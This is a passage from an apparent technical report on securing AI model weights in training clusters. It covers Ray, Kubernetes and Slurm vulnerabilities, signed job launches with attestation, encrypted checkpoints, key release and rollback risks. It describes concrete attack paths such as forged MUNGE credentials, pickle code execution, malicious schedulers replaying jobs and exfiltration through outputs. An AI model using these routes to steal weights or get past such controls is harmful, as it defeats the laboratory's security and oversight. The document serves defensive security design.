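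Oligo's researchers objected that many users didn't know about this rule, and that some deployment guides and templates made it easy to break by opening the dashboard to every network the machine was on. The dispute also made the flaw easier to miss, because many security scanners ignore disputed flaws and Google's open-source vulnerability database left this one out for a time. The database's current entry, OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), still marked the flaw as disputed in August 2026.

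The critics had the stronger argument about the default settings, because a warning in the documentation doesn't protect someone who copies a template. But Anyscale was right that requiring a login would not make Ray safe for untrusted code. A malicious library in a researcher's job already runs inside the cluster, and Ray would treat its requests as the researcher's.

Another flaw let an attacker reach Ray inside a trusted network through a developer's browser. Ray tried to block requests from web pages by rejecting any request labeled as coming from a browser, but Firefox and Safari let a page change that label. An attacker could combine this with DNS rebinding, which makes the browser treat a program on the user's own computer as part of the attacker's website. If a developer running Ray opened a malicious page, the attacker could then run commands on the developer's machine. According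 to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026), the flaw could also be used against other Ray systems on nearby networks.

Anyscale fixed CVE-2025-62593 in Ray 2.52.0, released in November 2025. In August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of those that attackers were using and gave federal agencies three days to update. Writing for Anyscale in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, Saglam (2026) said that every host and service inside the network boundary is "in effect, authorized to submit work to the cluster". A researcher's laptop with a web browser should therefore be outside that boundary.

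### Ray's new authentication

Ray 2.52.0 also introduced token authentication, which requires every machine and user to present a shared secret. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, described the feature as opt-out, but it was off by default. Miggo's *CVE-2025-34351* describes a separate flaw report about that default. In August 2026 Saglam described the feature as still opt-in.

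The default has since begun to change. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns on token authentication for single-machine clusters, and version 2.61 does so for all clusters. According to Ray's development guide, from 2.61 the main node will not start without a token unless the operator has disabled authentication. Clusters on older versions stay open until someone upgrades them or turns on authentication.

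The token would block a stranger who sends jobs to an exposed dashboard, which is how both ShadowRay campaigns began. It does much less against an attacker who is already running code in the cluster. All users share one token, it never expires, and Ray stores it unencrypted by default. When Ray runs on Kubernetes, the software that manages it can put the token in an environment variable, which any code in the same container can usually read. Ray also doesn't require the token for some connections within a machine, including those to the shared memory that tasks use to exchange data, so a weight process should never put weights in that memory.

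A newer option uses Kubernetes accounts to decide who may use each Ray cluster. It requires Ray 2.55 and KubeRay 1.6, which runs Ray on Kubernetes. An administrator gives each user the `ray:write` permission for a particular cluster. This makes it practical to give every team its own cluster and to remove one person's access without changing everyone's token. However, a user with the permission can still run any code in that cluster.

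### Kubernetes and its privileged helpers

Kubernetes offers much finer control than Ray. Each pod runs under a service account, an identity for programs, and role-based rules determine what the account may do. By default, Kubernetes puts a token for the account inside the pod. If a research pod's account has permission to create other pods, malicious code in the research pod can use the token to start one on a host that holds weights. Most research pods never need to contact Kubernetes, so operators should stop it from putting tokens in them.

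Kubernetes groups pods and secrets into namespaces. Anyone who can create pods in a namespace can start one that reads any secret stored there, even without permission to view secrets directly. Decryption keys should therefore never be stored as Kubernetes secrets in a namespace where researchers can start jobs.

Before Kubernetes accepts a pod, admission rules can reject it for requesting root access to the host, lacking a sandbox or using an unapproved image. OpenAI used such rules in 2024 to limit containers' privileges and network access on its research clusters. It also required several people to approve changes to the code that configures its infrastructure, and automated checks restored the expected settings, usually several times a day. Without such controls, an attacker could weaken the admission rules by changing the configuration code and letting the normal update process apply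 the change.

GPU clusters need exceptions to these rules. On each host, a device plugin reports the available GPUs to Kubernetes and specifies which device files to give to a container. Nvidia's GPU Operator installs the driver and Container Toolkit from privileged containers. An attacker who can change the image those containers use could gain root on all of the example model's 1,024 hosts by editing one line.

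Nvidia has also documented a weak default in how pods receive GPUs. The device plugin traditionally uses an environment variable, `NVIDIA_VISIBLE_DEVICES`, to specify which GPUs the Container Toolkit should provide. By default, a pod that hasn't requested a GPU can set this variable to `all` and get every GPU on the host. The driver still keeps the pod's GPU memory separate from that of other programs, but a data filter that should have no GPU could then attack the driver on a host where the weights are loaded. Operators can configure the toolkit to ignore the variable in unprivileged containers.

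### Slurm's root agents and shared key

Slurm has managed scientific supercomputers for two decades and also runs many AI clusters. Researchers usually log in to a shared machine to submit scripts. An agent called `slurmd` runs as root on each host so that it can start each job under the user's own Linux account. Jobs generally share a file system, and ordinary file permissions keep users out of each other's files. If a laboratory lets a whole team use one account, those permissions no longer separate its members, and any member's job can read the team's checkpoints.

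Many Slurm clusters use MUNGE to prove which user sent a message. Every host has the same secret key. An attacker who gains root on one host can read the key and forge messages from any user, including the administrator, so a sandbox escape on the least important machine could expose the whole cluster. Hosts that hold weights should therefore belong to a separate Slurm cluster with its own key.

In May 2022, SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, fixed a flaw that gave users without root access a similar power (CVE-2022-29500). A mistake in how Slurm handled credentials let any user impersonate Slurm's own account, which can run programs as root on every host.

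Slurm specifies which GPUs each job should use through an environment variable, which the job can change. Linux blocks access to the other GPUs only if the administrator has turned on Slurm's `ConstrainDevices` option, which is off by default.

### A scheduler that can't choose what reads the weights

Stricter settings reduce the number of people who can misuse an orchestrator, but the orchestrator's own code stays in the trusted code base. A laboratory could instead let the scheduler decide when and where a job runs, but not which code may read the weights.

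Working away from the cluster, reviewers first approve the weight process's image and sign a job description with a key that the orchestrator doesn't have. The signature has to cover more than the image, because an attacker can change what approved code does by changing its settings or attaching a folder of replacement Python files.

| Part of the signed description | What it prevents |
|---|---|
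| Hash of the image | Running different code |
| Command, settings and environment variables | Changing what the approved code does |
| Storage the job may attach | Loading unapproved files into the process |
| The checkpoint it may read | Using one model's job to open another model |
| Number of hosts and exclusive use of each | Adding hosts or placing a hostile job beside the weights |
| Job number, version and expiry date | Running an old job again |

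The scheduler then chooses 1,024 hosts and sends each one the description. A small launcher on the host checks the signature, compares the image with its hash and starts the program. The host's hardware produces an attestation of the software it booted, including the launcher. The key system checks the attestation and the signed description before it releases a decryption key to the job. If the scheduler sends a different image, the launcher won't run it. If it sends the job to a host with a modified launcher, the attestation doesn't match and the job doesn't get a key.

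Each process that handles weights should also verify the attestation of every machine it connects to, and the network should prevent other machines from joining later. A scheduler normally tells each process where to find the others, so a hostile scheduler could add its own machine to the group. In one common training method, each host temporarily collects every layer's weights from the other hosts, so a single false host could copy the whole model in one training step.

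This design fails if the orchestrator's usual agent still runs as root on the host, because root can read the weight process's memory. The launcher could replace the agent and accept only three commands: start a signed job, stop it, and report its status. The alternative is to keep the agent and run the weight process in a confidential virtual machine. Confidential Containers, an open-source project that works with Kata, takes this approach. A program inside the virtual machine rejects any request from Kubernetes that its policy doesn't allow, such as a request to open a shell, and the attestation covers the policy.

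For training, the launcher looks like the better choice because it avoids the overhead of confidential computing and adds work only when a job starts. If checking a 20 GB image took ten seconds, the 8,192 GPUs would lose about 23 GPU-hours in a run that lasts months. However, the launcher doesn't protect against a flaw in the host kernel or someone with physical control of the host.

Logs also need a new route because they count toward the limit on outbound traffic. Stealing the example model would take five years at a limit of 12.7 KB per second, which gives each host about 12 bytes per second. That is enough for a status code but not for ordinary logs, so detailed logs would have to stay inside the weight boundary.

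### What a hostile scheduler can still do

An attacker who controls the scheduler can stop jobs at will or refuse to run them. If the example model's run saved a checkpoint every ten minutes, each forced stop would waste five minutes of work on average, or 683 GPU-hours. The attacker could also slow the run by placing its hosts far apart in the network. The design can't prevent any of this, though operators would soon notice repeated stops.

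Replaying old jobs is more dangerous because, as with old enclave programs, an image's signature stays valid after someone finds a flaw in the image. The key system should therefore reject expired job descriptions and any version below a minimum that administrators raise after each security fix.

Accepting each job number only once would stop replays, but long training runs have to restart whenever hardware fails. The key system could allow a fixed number of restarts and require a new signature after that. It should also block a second copy while the first is running. Otherwise, the scheduler could run ten copies of an approved evaluation job and collect ten times the permitted output. A physical limit on the whole cluster's outbound traffic would prevent this even if the key system failed.

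The scheduler also has access to each job's start and stop times, GPU count and checkpoint frequency. These details reveal almost nothing about the weights, but a competitor could use them to estimate a model's size or work out which experiments the laboratory thought worth repeating.

Researchers would notice the restrictions mainly when they work on internals code. Weight-free and results-only jobs can stay on an ordinary Ray or Kubernetes cluster if its only route to the weights is the weight process's interface. Researchers can freely change images and open shells there. On the weight cluster, they can't attach a folder of edited code to a running job or open a shell to see why a job failed. Each change to the weight process needs a new signed description, so the design is practical only if most experiments can be sent to that process as data or checked graphs, without changing its code.

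## Saving and loading checkpoints across the boundary

Every checkpoint contains a full copy of the model, so a thief who can read one doesn't need to attack the training process. Checkpoints also pass through many programs, which write, upload, convert and test them and send them to inference servers. Research code must be able to start these jobs without being able to read the checkpoints.

The example model's checkpoint is seven times the size of its weights. Training usually keeps a 4-byte "master" copy of each weight beside the 2-byte one, because rounding to 2 bytes would erase many of the small changes that training makes. Common optimizers also keep two 4-byte running averages per weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square. That makes 14 bytes per weight, or 14 TB for the whole model and about 14 GB on each of the 1,024 hosts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*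 (2026) gives 12 bytes per weight, or 840 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model, because it leaves out the 2-byte copy, which a program can recreate by rounding. A thief needs only the 2-byte weights, which total 2 TB, to run the model.

### From the GPU to storage

Training programs usually save asynchronously so that the GPUs don't wait for storage. Each training process copies its share of the model from GPU memory to host memory, a step called staging, and then continues training. A background thread or process arranges the copy into files and uploads them. According to PyTorch's *distributed.checkpoint.md*, a checkpoint has at least one file per training process. With one process per GPU, the example model's checkpoint would have 8,192 files of about 1.7 GB each.

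PyTorch's developers tested this on a 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with 432 GPUs. They reduced the time each save held up training from 18.5 seconds to 1.5 seconds, partly by moving the background work into its own process, where it no longer competed with the training code for the Python interpreter. The whole save still took about 135 seconds. If the example model's run saved every ten minutes with the same delays, training would be held up for 0.25% of the run instead of 3.1%. *Cosmos 3* (2026) reports that asynchronous saving shortened the training of two models by 4% and 9%.

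These background processes could become part of a weight boundary, but today they usually handle plaintext.

| Where the plaintext is | What can usually read it |
|---|---|
| GPU memory | The training process and its GPU kernels |
| Staging copy in host memory | Every library in the training process, the saving process, administrators |
| Saving process | File-format code and the storage service's client library |
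| The host's own disk, if used | Other jobs under the same account, administrators |
| Shared storage | The storage service and anyone with permission to read the files |

Encrypted disks don't change the last row, because the storage service decrypts the files for anyone with permission.

How the saving process starts also affects what it can access. NVIDIA's *Async Checkpointing* describes software that can either fork a temporary process for each save or keep a separate one running. A forked process inherits any keys in the training process's host memory, while a separate one receives only what the training process sends it, which still includes the weights.

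Some designs keep plaintext checkpoints longer to speed up recovery. In an example from *BitSnap* (2025), a run at step 100 still has its checkpoints from steps 60 and 80 in shared host memory. PyTorch's developers also tested saving to each host's own storage, which cut a complete save from about 135 seconds to 47. If the files are on disk and unencrypted, a technician who replaces a failed host could take part of the model.

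The training processes also have to coordinate which process saves which data. PyTorch's developers note that this involves sending large pickled Python objects between machines. An attacker who controlled one host could therefore try to run code on the others during a save, much as in the ShadowMQ flaws.

### Loading, conversion and evaluation copies

Loading reverses these steps, so the weights again appear in plaintext in host memory. PyTorch can load a checkpoint onto a different number of GPUs than it was saved from, and each process may then need parts of several files. If each host's key could decrypt only that host's original share, a researcher could not load the model on a smaller cluster.

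Inference servers often need the weights in a different layout. In *FlashNext-RL* (2026), the training side collects each layer's pieces, renames them and puts the layer's 512 experts, its interchangeable sub-networks, into the order the inference software expects. Updating six inference engines with 260 GB of weights took 15–18 seconds, although sending the data over the network took only about 0.7 seconds for each receiving machine.

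Researchers often do this conversion with a separate script that opens the whole checkpoint and writes a new one. The script changes with the model's design, so it is internals code with access to every weight. Each conversion also leaves behind another full copy of the weights, and anyone who steals one copy has a version of the model. Converting one checkpoint of the example model per day for a 90-day run would create 180 TB of these copies.

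A technique from reinforcement learning could keep much of this code away from the weights. *WeightBridge* (Jiang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) maps the layout of weights in a training program to their layout in an inference server. The software gives every position in the checkpoint a unique number and runs the ordinary loading code on those numbers instead of the weights. Each number ends up where the corresponding weight should go. The result is a list of instructions for copying blocks of weights, sometimes with rows and columns swapped.

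Jiang and colleagues designed their method to speed up transfers, but it also suits a weight boundary. A sandbox without weights could run the researcher's loading code to produce the list, and the weight process could then check the list and copy the weights. The method works only if the loading code moves numbers without changing them. Quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits, changes the numbers, so it would need a reviewed operation inside the weight process.

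### Sending new weights to the samplers

In reinforcement learning, the inference servers that generate answers, called samplers, need new weights every training step or every few steps. Jiang and colleagues found that GPUs in one production workload spent up to 27% of running time waiting for weight transfers, so engineers have a strong reason to use the fastest method available.

Several groups have measured transfers of Kimi K2, a 1-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. PyPI's *Checkpoint Engine* describes Moonshot's own tool. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) compares three methods for the SGLang server, and *fabric-lib* (2025) describes the fastest transfer in the table. The tests used different hardware, so the times are only roughly comparable.

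| Method | Time | Additional plaintext |
|---|---|---|
| Files on disk (LMSYS) | Several minutes | A complete set of files |
| Broadcast from a few training GPUs (LMSYS) | 53 s | Temporary GPU buffers |
| Moonshot's checkpoint-engine, 256 GPUs | 16 s | Host memory and shared GPU buffers |
| Direct transfer from every training process (LMSYS) | 7.2 s | 32 GB of host memory per training process |
| fabric-lib, 256 GPUs to 128 | 1.2 s | Temporary GPU buffers |

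Moonshot's tool runs beside the inference servers. It copies pieces of the model from host memory to GPU memory and broadcasts them to the other machines. The weights arrive in a GPU buffer that the tool shares with the inference server, which then copies the parts it needs.

The tool's example command is convenient for testing a public model but would be dangerous near protected weights. It starts vLLM in the developer mode that lets callers run any method on the engine, makes it accept connections on every network interface, and allows Python code that comes with the model to run. A laboratory would have to replace these three settings with a narrow command that only the training side's weight processes can send.

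In fabric-lib, the training GPUs write directly into the inference GPUs' memory using RDMA. The software on the receiving machine doesn't detect the transfer, so it can't check it or record who sent it. The receiving machine should let only approved training hosts write to its memory, and let nobody read it over the network.

LMSYS's *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026) describes a background process that keeps the loaded weights in GPU memory and shares them with an inference server on the same machine when the server restarts. For a model with 1 trillion parameters, this cut loading time from about 495 seconds to 0.63 seconds. It could also help security, since the server can restart after a crash without a decryption key. But any program that can get the weights from the background process doesn't need the key either, so access to that process needs the same protection as the key.

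### Files that run code when a program opens them

A checkpoint can also contain an attack on the program that loads it. PyTorch's traditional format uses pickle, which was also behind the ShadowMQ flaws. Through a method called `__reduce__`, the file's author can name a function that Python calls when it loads the file, such as one that runs a shell command. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found attackers using such files to steal credentials and open reverse shells.

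Protected weights could be exposed if the process holding them loads a public model for comparison, or if someone tampers with a checkpoint before a run restarts. To reduce this risk, programs can set `weights_only=True`, which restricts PyTorch's loader to certain types of object and functions. PyTorch's documentation had treated this option as safe, but Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434* reports that Ji'an Zhou found a way to run commands through it. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10. It affected PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, and version 2.6.0 fixed it.

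Another flaw followed in January 2026. According to OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), the restricted loader didn't properly check some pickle instructions or the file's description of its stored data. A malicious checkpoint could corrupt the program's memory and might then run code. The restricted loader still interprets instructions from the file, so a format without instructions is a better choice.

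Safetensors is such a format. A file begins with a short text header that lists each tensor's name, number format, shape and position, and the raw numbers come after the header. For one of the example model's square matrices, the header would list a shape of 16,384 by 16,384, 2-byte numbers, and a position covering 536,870,912 bytes. The program reading the file can multiply the dimensions by the bytes per number to check that the sizes match, and never has to run anything in the file.

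Safetensors leaves out the code that turns the tensors into a working model. It also has no natural place for some of the state a training run needs to restart, such as its position in the data, although a program can store that separately as plain numbers. The format doesn't encrypt the weights or prove who wrote them.

Supplying the missing code brings back the original problem, because many public models with unusual designs come with Python files that run on the user's machine if the user sets `trust_remote_code`. Siddiq and colleagues found about 45,000 repositories with such code on five model-sharing platforms, including 36,697 on Hugging Face (1.74% of its models). None of the platforms fully sandboxed the code, and some users thought the option only let the software read a model's description.

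Most of these repositories are probably harmless. A search for known signs of malware mainly found unusual file formats and code that checks for virtual machines. But the study shows that safetensors doesn't make a model safe to load if its repository also supplies Python. A weight process should never turn on `trust_remote_code`. It should accept tensors in a plain format and accept new model designs as checked graphs.

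### Letting research code save a model it can't read

If the weight process handles encryption, research code can save a checkpoint without being able to read it. When a training loop requests a checkpoint, the weight process stages the weights and optimizer state in its own host memory, encrypts each file, and erases the staging copy before passing the encrypted files to an ordinary program for uploading. A failure or malicious code in the storage service or its client library therefore can't reveal the weights.

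The research code receives only a checkpoint's name, such as "run 12, step 5,000". It can use the name to ask for an evaluation or restart training from that point. It shouldn't be able to delete every checkpoint in a run, because an attacker who took over the research code could then destroy months of work.

The encryption should also detect changes. AES-GCM, a widely used method, adds a short tag to the encrypted data, and decryption fails if anyone has altered the data or the tag. The tag can also cover the run, step and file number, which prevents an attacker from replacing a file with a valid one from another checkpoint. When loading a checkpoint, the weight process should verify the tags before interpreting the contents.

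Encryption means that the laboratory doesn't have to trust its storage software. Encrypted checkpoints still have to stay behind the physical limit on outbound traffic, though, so the storage machines should have no open route to the internet. An attacker who has taken over the weight process could encrypt a checkpoint with their own key, or send out the real 32-byte key and collect the files from storage later. Either way, the attacker could decrypt all 14 TB.

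### How a process gets the key

The weight process can encrypt each checkpoint's files with a separate key. A key service then encrypts that key with a main key that never leaves the service, and the laboratory stores the encrypted key beside the checkpoint. To load the files, a process must have the key service decrypt the checkpoint's key. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the steps for a model in a confidential virtual machine.

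A verifier sends the virtual machine a new random number. The machine collects signed evidence about its CPU, its GPU and the software it started, and ties that evidence to the number so that an attacker can't reuse an earlier attestation. The verifier then compares the evidence with values the laboratory has approved.

Next, the key service checks the verifier's result and the requester's identity. It should also check that the job's signed description allows the job to open this particular checkpoint. If these checks pass, the service sends the key over a secure channel, and the process decrypts the weights in protected memory.

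As in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, AWS's key service encrypts its response with a public key from the attestation. But it normally returns plaintext when a request has no attestation, so the laboratory's rules have to reject unattested requests for checkpoint keys. Otherwise, one forgotten permission would let an administrator get a key without attestation. AWS's example policy releases keys only to a named role on a machine whose software matches specific measurements.

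This no longer requires a special enclave. In September 2025, AWS (2025) introduced attestation for ordinary rented machines, using a measurement that covers the machine's entire disk image. Changing one Python file in the image changes the measurement, so someone has to approve the new value before the machine can get a key. Approving every change would be tedious if the image contained research code, but is reasonable for a small weight process that changes every few weeks.

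### The cost of encryption

Encrypting the example model's checkpoint takes very little time. BoringSSL's *Add VAES and VPCLMULQDQ accelerated AES-GCM*, a code change to Google's encryption library, reaches 12.7 GB per second on an Intel Sapphire Rapids server chip, probably using one core. At that speed, each host would encrypt its 14 GB in 1.1 seconds. The library's older code would take 2.9 seconds on the same chip. An older AMD server chip reached 7.1 GB per second in BoringSSL's *Add VAES + AVX2 optimized AES-GCM*, or two seconds for the same 14 GB.

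All of this happens in the background while the GPUs continue training, and it takes little time compared with the 135 seconds PyTorch's developers measured for a complete save. Decryption is about as fast, so it would add about a second to a restart on the same number of hosts.

Encrypting transfers to samplers is harder because each receiver handles much more data. If the trainers divide the work evenly, each host sends 2 GB of weights, which takes 0.16 seconds to encrypt. But if two hosts share the example model for inference, each receives 1 TB. Decrypting that would take 77 seconds on one core and almost five seconds on 16. The data would also have to pass through host memory instead of going directly between GPUs. An isolated network that connects only approved weight processes is therefore more practical for frequent transfers, unless the network cards can do the encryption.

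### What stops working

Researchers often investigate a problem by opening a checkpoint and looking at the numbers. With encrypted files, they would have to rely on the same fixed statistics that the weight process reports for debugging graphs.

Merging models is easier to support. A researcher could send the names of two fine-tuned versions of a model and a weighting for each, and the weight process would average them and save the result under a new name. Unusual edits could use checked graphs with both checkpoints as inputs. The usual output limits should still apply when researchers merge in arbitrary weights of their own, because an attacker could design those weights to make the model reveal its other weights.

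Existing tools cause more trouble because many expect a path to a file they can open. An evaluation program can usually send its questions to an inference server instead. Tools that convert, compress or compare checkpoints, of which a laboratory may have dozens, need new versions that run inside the weight boundary. During the change, someone will probably ask for a temporary plaintext export, which should require approval from several people and have an expiry date.

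Losing the main key would make every checkpoint useless, which could waste 17.7 million GPU-hours of training for the example model. The laboratory could divide a backup of the key among five secure devices in different places, so that any three can recover it but one stolen device reveals nothing. The key service also needs spare machines. If it were unavailable for ten minutes when the run had to restart, 8,192 GPUs would sit idle, wasting 1,365 GPU-hours.

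Encryption doesn't prevent rollback, in which an attacker makes a system load an older checkpoint. The old files have valid tags because they are genuine, but they may date from before the model's safety training. The key service could record which checkpoint each job should use and refuse older ones. But when a run goes wrong, researchers need to return to an earlier checkpoint, sometimes one from several days before. A reasonable rule would let a training job return to any of its recent checkpoints automatically, but require a second person to approve anything older and any change to the checkpoint that serves users.
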